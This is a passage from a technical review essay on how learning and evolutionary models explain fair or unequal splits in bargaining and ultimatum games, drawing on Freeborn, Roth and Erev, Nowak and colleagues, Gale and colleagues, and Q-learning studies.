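After a hundred rounds in which 0.7 meets 0.2, A's demand has a weight of about 71 and B's about 21. A then invents a new demand only once in 72 rounds, and B once in 23. A would only lose by asking for less. Against A's usual demand, B can gain only by inventing a demand between 0.2 and 0.3, because anything higher clashes with that demand and earns nothing. One invention in ten falls in that range, and it leaves the split almost as unequal. Freeborn calls this an "inefficient-unfair trap".

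However, because B earns little, its weights grow slowly and it keeps experimenting for longer, which makes A's high demand fail more often. This can lead A to drop a very greedy demand before it becomes a habit, but the effect weakens as the weights grow.

Agents never completely stop inventing new demands, as Freeborn (2022) proved for an earlier version of the model in *The Invention of New Strategies in Bargaining Games*. An agent's total weight can grow only by a limited amount per round, so its chance of inventing in round $n$ shrinks no faster than $1/n$, and the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ has no upper limit. In practice this helps very little, because a player that earns 0.4 per round will invent only about six new demands between round 10,000 and round 100,000, and each will start with a weight of about 1 against a total of 4,000 or more.

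### How unfair are the outcomes?

Freeborn simulated 10,000 pairs of agents for 10,000 rounds each. On average, they reached an efficiency of 0.78 and a fairness of 0.81. Efficiency is the fraction of the resource that the two agents received, averaged over all rounds, including the chaotic early ones.

The fairness figure is harder to read. The formula printed in the paper is the average absolute difference between the players' rewards, so a perfectly fair pair would score 0. But Freeborn treats higher scores as fairer and reports a score of 1 for purely random play. Subtracting the printed formula from 1 doesn't quite fix this, because the rewards of two random players differ by 1/6 in an average round, which would give a score of 0.83. The reported figures make sense if we first average each player's rewards over the whole run and then compare the averages:

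$$\text{fairness} = 1 - |\bar r_1 - \bar r_2|.$$

The 2022 paper supports this reading because it directly reports an average gap of 0.20. A fairness of 0.81 therefore means that the better-off player's share exceeded the other's by 19 per cent of the whole resource. Like other measures of equality, the score does not reflect waste.

Giving the agents more rounds made them more efficient but no fairer. In runs of 100,000 rounds that also began without any demands, Freeborn found that the agents together received 0.86 of the resource, with a gap of 0.21 between them.

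Some of the waste arises because two random decimals almost never add up to exactly 1. This seems to be a minor cause, since the waste fell only from about 16 per cent to 12 when Freeborn restricted demands to multiples of 0.05. Much of the rest presumably comes from old, badly matched demands that the players still sometimes draw.

### What forgetting changes

If agents get stuck because their early successes weigh too much, forgetting might help. Freeborn tried several forms of forgetting, as well as a version in which the chance of inventing never falls. The table gives the results at selected settings. The last two columns, calculated from the first two, show the average percentage of the resource that each player received.

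| Learning rule | Efficiency | Fairness | Better-off player | Worse-off player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forgetting | 0.78 | 0.81 | 48.5 | 29.5 |
| Forgetting in proportion to weight (24% chance per round) | 0.87 | 0.84 | 51.5 | 35.5 |
| Forgetting any demand with equal chance (12% chance per round) | 0.90 | 0.74 | 58 | 32 |
| All weights shrink by 0.3% per round | 0.88 | 0.82 | 53 | 35 |
| Only the last 160 rounds count | 0.82 | 0.82 | 50 | 32 |
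| Constant invention, 0.6% of rounds | 0.76 | 0.71 | 52.5 | 23.5 |
| Constant invention, 32% of rounds | 0.35 | 0.99 | 18 | 17 |

Under proportional forgetting, an agent sometimes loses one unit of weight from one of its demands, and heavier demands are more likely to lose it. If this happens in 24 per cent of rounds, an agent that has settled on a single demand loses 0.24 units per round on average. A demand below 0.24 then loses weight faster than it gains it. A partner that takes more than 0.76 leaves room only for such demands, so very unequal splits can't last. Forgetting also keeps the total weight low enough for a better-matched demand to replace an old one. But when the chance of forgetting reaches 50 per cent, even a demand for half the resource can't keep its weight, and efficiency falls to 0.35.

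Under uniform forgetting, every demand on the list is equally likely to lose a unit, whatever its weight. Losing a unit barely changes a demand that weighs 500 but eliminates a recent invention that weighs 1. This clears away unsuccessful demands, which helps the players coordinate. It can also erase one player's high demand before its weight has had time to grow, leaving the other player's high demand unopposed, which is why fairness falls to 0.74. The worse-off player still receives slightly more than it would without forgetting, 32 per cent instead of 29.5, because so much less is wasted.

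With more frequent uniform forgetting, bad luck is less likely to hit only one player, and fairness recovers to 0.83 when the chance of forgetting is 30 per cent. This recovery may be partly temporary, because the 2022 paper's longer runs at the same setting ended with an average gap of 0.26, or a fairness of 0.74. Those agents began with demands for nothing and for everything, but starting demands made little difference in Freeborn's other long runs. Fairness is more likely to have been higher in the shorter runs because many pairs had not yet settled on an unequal split.

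Agents that invent new demands at a low constant rate reach less fair outcomes than agents in the basic model, because the first to invent gets a head start. These agents start with a demand of 0, since they need something to play when they are not inventing. The first agent to invent a demand therefore faces a partner that asks for nothing. Whatever it demands will succeed and gain weight until its partner also invents a demand, which often takes a hundred rounds or more.

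If the agents invent new demands in about a third of all rounds, they become almost perfectly equal but waste nearly two thirds of the resource. Pure guessing would waste about as much. Two random demands are compatible half the time, and compatible demands add up to 2/3 of the resource on average, so guessing delivers 1/3 of it. The agents have no convention for dividing the resource and are equal only because neither keeps an advantage for long.

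More exploration therefore improves efficiency at first, and later improves fairness but reduces efficiency. Both improve only in a fairly narrow range in between. Freeborn concludes that such models can explain how a sense of fairness evolved only if real rates of invention fall within that range.

### Inventing a rule about who gives way

Invention is less risky when agents invent ways to coordinate instead of amounts to demand. In *Invention and Evolution of Correlated Conventions*, Herrmann and Skyrms (2025) modelled a growing population that plays Hawk-Dove, a game in which two agents contest a resource. Two aggressive "hawks" get 0 each, and two passive "doves" get 2 each. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 3 and the dove gets 1. Without invention, the population tends towards half hawks and half doves, with both types earning 1.5 on average.

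The new strategies are rules such as "play hawk if my thumb is longer than yours, and dove otherwise". If everyone follows the same rule, every meeting pairs one hawk with one dove and the average payoff rises to 2. But a new rule has no immediate advantage. Its first follower earns 0.5 against hawks and 2.5 against doves, which averages 1.5, the same as everyone else. A follower does better only when meeting another follower.

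Rules therefore spread slowly. After 100 rounds, a single rule had taken over more than three quarters of the population in only 5.6 per cent of runs, and after 600 rounds in 26.2 per cent. The first rule invented had an advantage, but 40.6 per cent of the winning rules were invented later.

Here, early luck determines only which of many equally efficient rules the population adopts, whereas in Freeborn's model it determines how much one player gets at the other's expense. The adopted rule still treats individuals unequally, because each agent keeps its traits. Under the thumb rule, the agent with the longest thumb gets 3 in every meeting and the one with the shortest gets 1. New agents receive random traits, so the advantage isn't inherited.

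### When exploration fades

In Freeborn's basic model, exploration fades because the weights keep growing. Designers of reinforcement learning systems often reduce exploration deliberately. Either way, an agent that stops trying an action also stops learning what that action would earn.

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025), in *Learning to Charge More*, proved that trial and error can lock in a price among competing firms that use Q-learning. The firms experiment for a limited time and then always choose the price with the highest estimated value. Suppose all the estimates start at zero and every firm charges the same high price throughout the experimental phase. That price then has a positive estimate while every other price still has an estimate of zero, so the firms never discover that undercutting would be more profitable. Firms can get stuck at a low, competitive price in the same way. The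 proof shows only that lock-in has a positive probability, which may be small.

Likewise, in a demand game, a Q-learner that has earned 0.3 by demanding 0.3 and has never tried 0.4 will keep demanding 0.3, even if its partner only ever demands half. Starting conditions can also lead to unequal results for identical agents. In a hiring model from *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* (2024), a firm that initially offers half the surplus to each of two identical candidates can still end up splitting it unequally with both, and in different proportions.

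One remedy is to weaken the influence of early experience. *Learning Compositional Negation in Populations of Roth-Erev and Neural Agents* (2020) found that resetting accumulated rewards often freed Roth-Erev learners from poor strategies in a communication game. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues found that neural-network agents also rely too heavily on early experience, and that periodically resetting part of the network improved their performance. The problem extends to language models. According to *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models perform worse if their choices lose variety early in training, but losing variety only in the final steps does little harm.

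Another remedy is to never stop exploring. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) shows that Q-learners with a small but permanent rate of exploration eventually abandon high prices they had settled on through insufficient learning. They move to the strict Nash equilibrium, where either player would lose by changing its own action. But in a demand game, every exact split that gives both players something is a strict equilibrium, so permanent exploration need not lead to the equal one. How the agents explore also matters.

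In *Equity dynamics in bargaining without information exchange* (Nax, 2015), agents know as little as Freeborn's but nearly always end up close to equality. They adjust their demands in small steps instead of drawing new ones at random. After a success, an agent occasionally asks for one step more. After a failure, it may ask for one step less, and it is more likely to do so the larger its demand.

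If two players start from a 70:30 split and adjust their demands in steps of 10, either may raise its demand first, but the richer player is more likely to concede afterwards. The next adjustment has a probability of about 32 per cent of leading to 60:40 and about 14 per cent of leading to 80:20, and otherwise leads back to 70:30. Over many adjustments, this moves the players towards an equal split. The result depends on the assumption that agents with larger demands concede more readily, for which Nax cites experiments with people. If both players were equally likely to concede, the split would drift without tending towards the middle.

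Equality can also gain an advantage if dissatisfied agents explore more. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) analyses learners whose rate of exploration depends on their own payoff. When exploration is rare, they spend almost all their time in states where the player most likely to explore is as satisfied as possible. If two players respond to their payoffs in the same way, this should favour an equal split, because under any other split the poorer player is more likely to explore and upset it. The poorer player also explores more in Freeborn's basic model, but as both players' weights grow, it explores too rarely to undo an unequal split.

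## Why do responders hold out for more than the minimum in the ultimatum game?

A responder who refuses 1 coin out of 10 ends up with nothing, but people often refuse such offers. Proposers mostly offer 40 to 50 per cent of the total. *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) cites experiments in which about half of all responders rejected offers below 30 per cent. When experimenters ask responders for the smallest offer they would accept, the average answer is usually between 20 and 35 per cent (Rand, Tarnita and colleagues, *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*, 2013).

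Low offers are also rare. Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, tabulate the first two rounds of an experiment in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States. Of 232 offers, 105 were close to half, and responders refused 16 of them. Only 26 offers were for about a quarter or less, and responders refused 16 of those. Proposers may avoid low offers partly because responders often refuse them, and responders may continue to refuse low offers partly because they seldom receive them.

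### Why refusing becomes cheap

Refusing a low offer costs the responder much less than it costs the proposer. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) gives the example of a proposer who offers 1 euro out of 10 to someone who would have accepted 2. The refusal costs the responder 1 euro, but the proposer could have kept 8 by offering 2. Proposers therefore have a much stronger reason to raise offers that fail than responders have to start accepting them.

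Responders have only a weak reason to accept low offers, and it almost disappears once proposers stop making them. If one offer in a hundred is for 1 coin, a responder that refuses such offers loses an average of 0.01 coins per game, and if nobody offers 1 coin, it loses nothing.

Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, worked out what follows in a small version of the game with 4 coins. A proposer offers either 2 coins, which the responder always accepts, or 1 coin, which it may refuse. Let $x$ be the fraction of proposers who offer 2 and $y$ the fraction of responders who would accept 1. Under the replicator dynamics,

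$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(2-3y), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = y(1-y)(1-x).$$

An offer of 2 leaves the proposer with 2 coins, while an offer of 1 earns it $3y$ coins on average. Proposers therefore keep offering 2 as long as fewer than two thirds of responders would accept 1. The factor $1-x$ in the second equation is the share of low offers. When this share reaches zero, responders are no longer under pressure to accept low offers.

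This explanation isn't yet convincing, because it relies on low offers disappearing completely. If even a few remained, responders would slowly learn to accept them. Gale and colleagues therefore added noise, so that a small fraction of each population picks a strategy at random. Random proposers keep making some low offers, which favours responders who accept. Random responders accept and refuse equally often, which pulls $y$ back towards one half.

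If the responders' noise is more than $3 + 2\sqrt{2}$ (about 5.8) times the proposers' noise, a population that starts with enough refusers can keep them. At a ratio of ten, about 53 per cent of responders end up willing to accept 1 coin. Offering 1 coin then earns a proposer about 1.6 coins on average, so proposers still prefer to offer 2. When both noise levels are low, only their ratio matters, so refusal can survive however small they are.

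### A pie of 40

In their main model, Gale and colleagues used a pie of 40, with offers and acceptance thresholds from 1 to 40. If $x_i$ is the fraction of proposers who offer $i$, $\pi_i$ is what that offer earns and $\bar\pi$ is the average among proposers, then

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = (1-\delta)\,x_i(\pi_i - \bar\pi) + \delta\left(\tfrac{1}{40} - x_i\right).$$

Here $\delta$ is the fraction of proposers who misread the game and pick an offer at random. Responders follow the same kind of equation, with their own noise level. The calculations started with every offer and threshold equally common.

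| Responders' noise compared with proposers' | Usual offer out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Ten times as high | 9 |
| Equal (for example, 0.1 for both) | 7 |
| A tenth | 2 or 3 |
| A hundredth | 1 |

Where the usual offer is 9, nearly all proposers offer exactly that, and the responders' thresholds are spread between 1 and 9. Responders almost never refuse, but enough of them would refuse 8 that proposers do better by offering 9.

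Gale and colleagues argue that responders are likely to be noisier than proposers, because people pay less attention when little is at stake. When they made each side's noise depend on how much its choice mattered, responders ended up two to three and a half times as noisy as proposers, and the usual offer was 9 at every setting they list. Tying noise to stakes is plausible for people, who have many other things to attend to, but less natural for software agents, which often explore at a fixed rate whatever the stakes. If both sides were equally noisy, the usual offer would be 7.

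But 9 out of 40 is only 22.5 per cent, about half of what people usually offer. With noise that depends on the stakes, offers fell to 10 even when everyone began by offering and demanding 20. Having up to 95 per cent of the noisy players choose 20 didn't keep offers near 20 either. Noise can preserve only thresholds that lose responders almost nothing, and a responder who insists on 20 when others are offering 10 loses 10 in almost every game, so such responders soon die out.

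The modeller can raise the offer by making random responders favour thresholds somewhat above the usual ones, but then the result depends largely on the choice of noise. Gale and colleagues warn against attaching importance to the 20 per cent figure. They suggest people offer more because they bring habits from everyday bargaining, where proposers have less power.

Even the figure of 9 depends heavily on the type of noise. Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that a threshold drawn at random from the whole range averages half the pie, so the noise itself pushes thresholds up. When they instead used small random steps away from an agent's current strategy, they needed a much higher rate of noise to reach the same offers, 75 per cent rather than 15 per cent in the cases they illustrate.

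### The same learning rule in three games

Roth and Erev studied agents that learn only from their own payoffs, following the Roth-Erev rule. A proposer chooses how much of a pie of 10 to demand for itself, from 1 to 9, and a responder chooses the highest demand it will accept. In some versions, a little of each payoff also reinforces neighbouring choices, and the weights on all choices shrink by 0.1 per cent per round.

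They compared the ultimatum game with two others in which the subgame-perfect equilibrium also gives one side nearly everything. In the market game, several buyers bid for one object and the highest bidder gets it, so competition should drive the price up until the seller gets almost all the gains. In the best-shot game, two players contribute in turn to a shared good, and only the larger contribution counts. The first player should contribute nothing and earn \$3.70, leaving the second to pay for the good and earn \$0.42.

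People learned to play the market game and the best-shot game roughly as predicted. By the tenth round of the market game, between about 40 and over 70 per cent of bids were at the highest possible prices, depending on the country. In the best-shot game, every first player who knew both sides' payoffs had learned to contribute nothing. In the ultimatum game, people's demands stayed far from the prediction.

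The simulated agents behaved similarly. Starting from random weights, the median first player in the best-shot game was more than 90 per cent likely to contribute nothing by round 300, and buyers in the market game quickly settled on the highest bid. In the ultimatum game, one version of the rule drops any action whose probability falls below 1 per cent. With this version, 9 was the most common demand in only 5 of 100 runs after 100,000 rounds.

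Responders hold out for more than the minimum because they learn to accept low offers more slowly than proposers learn what to demand. A proposer whose demand for 6 succeeds adds 6 to that demand's weight, while a responder who accepts an offer of 1 adds only 1 to the weight of its threshold. Proposers therefore settle on moderate demands before responders have learned to accept extreme ones. After that, each accepted offer strengthens whatever threshold the responder was using, whether strict or lenient.

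Refusal is much harder to sustain in the best-shot game. A first player who contributes makes \$0.42, while one who contributes nothing makes \$3.70 if the second player contributes, so contributing nothing is better if more than about 11 per cent of second players would contribute. In the 4-coin ultimatum game, a low offer is better only if more than 67 per cent of responders would accept it. A population in which half refuse can therefore sustain good offers in the ultimatum game, but first players in the best-shot game would still do better by contributing nothing.

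Roth and Erev also started their agents from the choices people made in the first two rounds in each country. The last two columns below show how many of 100 simulations had a usual demand above half the pie.

| Country | Usual human demand, round 1 | Usual human demand, round 10 | Simulations above half, round 10 | Simulations above half, round 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 50% | 60% | 49 | 71 |
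| Japan | 50% | 55% and 60% | 16 | 21 |
| United States | 50% | 50% | 10 | 32 |
| Slovenia | 50% | 50% | 1 | 5 |

The simulations for Israel and Slovenia diverged much as the players did. The match for Japan is weaker, since few simulations had moved by round 10, but the Japanese players had. Even so, one simple rule, with no information about culture beyond the opening moves, predicted which country would move most and which would stay at half.

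However, the rule explains only why agents remain near an equal split, not how they get there. In the 100 runs from random weights, the most common demand was 5 in 18 runs and 6 in 23, while proposers usually demanded less than half in another 18. An agent has a good chance of staying near an equal split only if it starts there. It is reasonable to assume that people do, since their most common first demand was half in all four countries, but an agent that starts from random choices lacks this advantage.

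The effect also doesn't necessarily last. The different versions of the rule gave similar results for roughly the first 10,000 rounds, but after a million rounds, all five runs of the version with experimentation and forgetting had reached a demand of 9. Software agents, unlike people, can play that many rounds, and some learn much faster. Zhong, Wu and Kimbrough (2002), in *Cooperative Agent Systems*, found that a simple relative of Q-learning with no memory of earlier moves led to offers below 10 out of 63.

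### A reputation for refusing

In the models discussed so far, refusal survives because responders lose little by refusing. Nowak and colleagues gave responders something to gain from refusing, by letting proposers find out which offers a responder had accepted from other proposers.

Suppose there are 10 coins, and proposers can offer either 1 or 4. Consider three types of agent, who play both roles:

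- A selfish agent offers 1 and accepts anything.
- A tolerant agent offers 4 but would accept 1.
- A strict agent offers 4 and refuses 1.

Without information about the past, tolerant and strict agents earn the same as long as everyone offers 4, so their proportions drift at random. If tolerant agents become common enough, selfish ones can exploit them and spread. Nowak and colleagues show that the population eventually becomes entirely selfish.

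Now suppose that proposers who would normally offer 4 sometimes learn that a responder accepts low offers, and then offer that responder less. Tolerant agents then earn slightly less than strict ones, so strict agents replace them, rather than the proportions of the two drifting. Even a tiny reduction is enough, because the two types would otherwise earn the same. The outcome still depends on the starting mix of agents. If there are no tolerant agents and responders known to accept low offers receive half a coin less on average, selfish agents take over only if they start as more than 65 per cent of the population.

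The full model allows any offer $p$ and threshold $q$ between 0 and 1. In each generation, 100 agents play an average of 50 games in each role, and a fraction $w$ of the population learns of each accepted offer. A proposer offers its own $p$ or the lowest amount it knows the responder has accepted, whichever is smaller. It also has a 10 per cent chance of trying a slightly lower offer. When nobody learns about past games, offers and thresholds fall close to zero. As $w$ rises, both approach one half, with thresholds slightly below offers.

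To get this result, Nowak and colleagues had to restrict strategies so that an agent can't demand more as a responder than it would keep as a proposer ($p + q \le 1$). Without this condition, a responder whose threshold everyone knew could demand almost everything, because the proposer would have to meet that demand or get nothing. Good information would then lead to offers near 1 instead of one half. With the condition, any agent whose threshold exceeds one half must make offers that it would itself reject.

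The assumption about information is plausible in a village or a market with public records, but the restriction is harder to justify. Nowak and colleagues interpret it to mean that agents don't regard the proposer's role as inferior. This might make sense for agents who regularly swap roles, but an agent that is always a responder makes no offers, so the restriction can't limit its demands.

### Offering what one would accept

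In 2002, Karen Page and Martin Nowak proposed another mechanism, which they called empathy. Each agent offers the smallest amount it would itself accept, so its strategy is a single number. This rules out the tolerant agents that undermined fairness in the previous model.

Suppose two types of agent play for 10 coins. One type offers 4 coins and accepts no less than 4, while the other offers 1 and accepts no less than 1. Each pair plays twice, swapping roles. Two agents of the same type earn 10 coins each over the two games. When the types meet, the agent with the higher demand keeps 6 coins as proposer and refuses the offer of 1 as responder, so it earns 6 in total and the other agent earns 4. The type with the higher demand therefore earns more on average once it makes up over 40 per cent of the population, while the other type needs over 60 per cent.

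By the same calculation, whichever demand is closer to half has the advantage. If one type demands 5 and the other 6, the first earns 6 when they meet and the second earns 4. An equal split has this advantage over every other demand, so random changes can move a population towards it. But no single agent gains by leaving an established convention, so a population that has settled on offers of 1 will move away from them only after enough random changes.

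The equal split here depends on agents offering exactly the least they would accept. People typically offer more than that, and separate learning rules for proposing and responding don't make the two amounts match. A designer could build that match into an agent, but this would be close to building in the fair result.

### When payoffs matter only a little

The model by Rand and colleagues has neither reputation nor a fixed link between offers and thresholds. All 100 agents play one another, and then one agent chosen at random copies another. An agent's chance of being copied is proportional to $e^{w\pi}$, where $\pi$ is its average payoff and $w$ is now the intensity of selection. At $w = 0.1$, an agent with a payoff of 1 is only about 11 per cent more likely to be copied than one with a payoff of 0. Sometimes, instead of copying, an agent picks a new offer and threshold at random from the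 whole range.

Offers and thresholds both fall close to zero when selection is strong, and both average about one half when it is extremely weak. At several settings in between, offers average 30 to 50 per cent and thresholds 20 to 35 per cent, which matches the human figures. The more often agents pick new strategies at random, the stronger selection must be to get this match.

Two effects help fair strategies. If new strategies are rare, each one competes with a population that shares a single strategy. As in Page and Nowak's model, an agent who offers and demands 4 coins then has an advantage over one who offers and demands 1. If new strategies are common, proposers meet responders with many different thresholds. If these thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an offer of $p$ is accepted with probability $p$ and, when accepted, leaves the proposer with $1-p$. The proposer therefore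 earns $p(1-p)$ on average, which is highest when the offer is half the total.

Rand and colleagues found that when selection was not too strong, the most common strategy, not just the average, had a threshold above zero and an offer above its threshold. They take this as evidence that weak selection does more than let the averages drift towards the middle of the range. In an experiment, they also found that people who were less certain how well others were doing made higher offers and demands.

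Akdeniz and van Veelen are not persuaded, and their objections seem to me strong. 

As in the model of Gale and colleagues, random draws from the whole range raise offers and thresholds, while selection lowers them. A modeller can get almost any average between zero and one half by weakening selection. When Akdeniz and van Veelen limited each change to at most 0.1 in either direction, offers and thresholds fell, and selection had to be even weaker to raise them again.

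Very weak selection also produces the wrong kind of variation. When changes are rare, nearly everyone in a simulated population has the same strategy at any one time, but that strategy wanders over almost the whole range. The average offer is below the average threshold nearly as often as above it. In real populations, people have quite different thresholds, and the populations differ from one another much less than the simulated population does over time. Weak selection can therefore bring the averages near one half only by making payoffs almost irrelevant, which is an odd assumption about agents that are supposed to learn from payoffs.

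### What people's thresholds look like

Explanations based on noise also have trouble explaining how responders' thresholds are distributed, which averages don't show. Akdeniz and van Veelen pooled eight experiments in which responders stated in advance what they would accept. More people chose thresholds between 25 and 50 per cent than below 25 per cent. They argue that the lowest thresholds should be the most common if refusing never brings a benefit and survives only because of errors.

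This counts against the model of Gale and colleagues, in which only noise keeps strict responders in the population. The objection is harder to apply to the model of Rand and colleagues, in which the most common strategy did have a threshold above zero. This is probably because agents in that model copy an offer and a threshold together, so a strict threshold can spread along with a successful offer.

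Akdeniz and van Veelen also pooled eleven experiments in which responders reacted to actual offers. A responder who cares only about money but sometimes makes mistakes should still accept any positive offer more than half the time. These responders refused very low offers more often than they accepted them, so mistakes alone can't explain their behaviour.

Reputation is the only mechanism considered here that rewards refusing an offer. But players in anonymous, one-off experiments have no reputation to protect, so reputation can explain their refusals only if they carry over a readiness to refuse from situations where others would hear about it.

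## When do reinforcement learning agents settle on an even split in bargaining?

When the same two agents bargain repeatedly, the responder has a new reason to refuse a low offer, because refusing may bring a better one next time. *Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents can learn this by having two Q-learners play the ultimatum game with each other for 100 million rounds. Each agent was rewarded only for its own payoff. Most pairs still settled on an even split when the learning rate was low and the discount factor was high.

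### Three offers and a memory of one round

The proposer divides 1 unit by offering 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8. At the same time, the responder picks its acceptance threshold from the same three numbers. The agents swap roles every round and keep a separate table of Q-values for each role. The state is the previous round's offer and threshold, so an agent can react differently to an accepted offer of 0.3 than to a rejected one. Each agent explores at random in 1 per cent of rounds.

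Zheng and colleagues examined four combinations of learning rate $\alpha$ and discount factor $\gamma$ in detail, using a higher exploration rate of 10 per cent.

| $\alpha$ | $\gamma$ | Where the agents end up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Mostly offers and thresholds of 0.5, otherwise 0.3 for both |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Offers and thresholds of 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | An unstable mixture, including offers of 0.5 to responders who would accept 0.3 |
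| 0.9 | 0.1 | Responders accept anything, and proposers offer almost at random |

At $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, with 1 per cent exploration, more than 80 per cent of offers and thresholds end up at 0.5, averaged over many runs. This average combines a majority of pairs that play fairly almost all the time with a minority that stay at 0.3.

### How a pair ends up at half or at 0.3

In the first phase, the agents abandon combinations that fail. They drop the threshold of 0.8 first, because only an offer of 0.8 meets it. Proposers then stop offering 0.8, which always succeeds but leaves them only 0.2. An offer of 0.3 to a responder with a threshold of 0.5 earns both agents nothing, so this combination disappears too. After about 60,000 rounds, nearly every deal succeeds.

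Of the three remaining combinations, an offer of 0.5 to a responder who would accept 0.3 doesn't last. The responder already gets 0.5, so it would gain nothing immediately by raising its threshold. The proposer eventually tries 0.3, finds that the responder accepts it, and keeps 0.7 from then on.

The pair is now at an offer and threshold of 0.3. The responder sometimes tries a threshold of 0.5, which makes the deal fail. If the proposer then offers 0.5, both agents start earning 0.5 per round and grow used to it. If the proposer sticks to 0.3, the responder goes back to accepting 0.3, and the pair grows used to that instead.

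A pair that has reached an even split can also return to an uneven one early in training. A responder that lowers its threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 loses nothing at first, but the proposer may then learn to offer less. Once the Q-values have settled, a random move rarely changes the pair's behavior.

### What a refusal is worth

A simple calculation shows why the discount factor $\gamma$ matters. Suppose the roles are fixed, a setup in which Zheng and colleagues got very similar results. A responder that accepts 0.3 in every round gets a total of $0.3/(1-\gamma)$. If it refuses once and then receives 0.5 in every later round, it gets $0.5\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so refusing is better if $\gamma$ is above 0.6. At $\gamma = 0.9$, refusing once yields 4.5 rather than 3, and the responder would still gain overall if it lost four rounds in a row. At $\gamma = 0.1$, the responder loses more by refusing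 once than it could ever win back.

This fits the simulations quite well. At $\gamma = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.12$, Zheng and colleagues found the fair split about as often as the low one.

But a patient proposer can hold out too. If it expects the responder to give in after one failed round, sticking to an offer of 0.3 is worth $0.7\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, while conceding immediately is worth $0.5/(1-\gamma)$. Holding out is better if $\gamma$ is above 5/7, or about 0.71. At $\gamma = 0.9$, each side does best by holding out if the other will soon give in.

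The responder probably wins this contest more often because it loses less when a round fails. It gives up the 0.3 it could have accepted, while the proposer gives up the 0.5 it could have kept by offering half. Whichever agent wins gains the same 0.2 per round.

Raising the low offer weakens the responder's position. If the low offer is 0.1, the responder loses only 0.1 in a failed round and could gain 0.4 per round. If the low offer is 0.45, it loses 0.45 and could gain only 0.05 per round, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ it only breaks even by refusing once. In the simulations, nearly all agents were fair when the low offer was 0.1, and about 80 per cent were fair when it was 0.25. At 0.45, fair and low choices were about equally common.

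The same reasoning suggests why responders don't push for more than half. A responder holding out for 0.6 would lose 0.5 in each failed round, while the proposer would lose only 0.4. When the options were 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, almost no responders demanded 0.6. As in Young's model, the side that already has more concedes more easily.

Patience doesn't always help fairness, however. *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty, 2026) studied populations of proposers and responders who inherit their strategies instead of learning them. An agent always chooses half, always chooses a small share $l$, or bases its choice on the partner's last move. If each pair meets only once, then of the two splits, only the low one is stable.

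In repeated games, proposers who copy the responder's last demand do well with responders who always insist on half. Together they can resist a small number of agents who always offer and accept the low share, however long the game lasts. Responders who copy the proposer's last offer are less reliable. They refuse a stubborn proposer once and then give in, which makes stubbornness profitable if the chance of another round is above

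$$\delta_c = \frac{0.5}{1-l}.$$

For $l = 0.3$ this is 5/7, as above, and for $l = 0.05$ it is about 0.53. When Mandal and colleagues started populations at the low split and made payoffs matter enough, fairness became more common with a 30 per cent chance of another round than with a 90 per cent chance. Longer games gave proposers more time to profit from responders who gave in.

The two models don't really contradict each other. A long future makes holding out worthwhile for both sides. In the Q-learning model, responders can learn to keep insisting on half, whereas a compliant responder in the evolutionary model always gives in after one refusal.

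### Why slow learning helps

Zheng and colleagues also derived a boundary that involves the learning rate. Take a proposer that has long succeeded with offers of 0.3. It values this offer at $0.7/(1-\gamma)$ and an offer of half at $0.5/(1-\gamma)$. Now the responder refuses. The proposer earns nothing this round and expects to do best by offering half from the next round on, so its estimate for the low offer becomes

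$$(1-\alpha)\,\frac{0.7}{1-\gamma} + \alpha\gamma\,\frac{0.5}{1-\gamma}.$$

This falls to the value of offering half when

$$\alpha = \frac{0.2}{0.7 - 0.5\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, a proposer switches to offering half after a single refusal if its learning rate $\alpha$ is above 0.8. At $\alpha = 0.1$, one refusal lowers its estimate for the refused offer only from 7 to 6.75, still well above its estimate of 5 for offering half. It would take 16 such refusals, with no successes in between, for the proposer to switch.

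The formula can't explain why a small $\alpha$ favours fairness. If anything, it suggests the opposite, because fast learners concede sooner. It does seem to explain why forgetful proposers offer half to responders who would accept less. The proposer concedes after one refusal, but by then the responder has often gone back to a threshold of 0.3. At $\alpha = \gamma = 0.9$, a pair at 0.3 moves to this combination about 47 per cent of the time. Zheng and colleagues found that the boundary closely matched the region where this combination appears, except when $\gamma$ was close to 1.

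The formula also covers only the proposer. Zheng and colleagues tried the same method for the responder but couldn't get a boundary, because a responder with a low threshold gains only when the proposer happens to offer more.

A better explanation is that slow learning helps by keeping the agents' reactions consistent. After a refusal, the agents are in a new state, with an offer of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5. A slow learner can learn a consistent response to this state, such as offering half, without first giving up its low offer in other states. At $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, pairs in this state moved directly to the fair split more than 70 per cent of the time. At $\alpha = 0.9$, each new result almost erases what an agent had learned before, so a responder can't learn to expect a better offer after refusing.

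### Is it enough to maximise long-run reward?

Zheng and colleagues show in simulations that agents with no concern for fairness can learn to split evenly. They conclude that maximising accumulated reward is "sufficient to trigger fair acts", without reputation, empathy or any other outside influence, but the result depends on much more than the agents' goal.

The agents play a repeated game with partners who remember the last round. The folk theorem shows that patient players can sustain almost any division in such a game, so pursuing long-run reward can't by itself explain why agents settle on an equal split. Repetition, like reputation, can explain why people refuse low offers from strangers only if those people carry over habits from other dealings.

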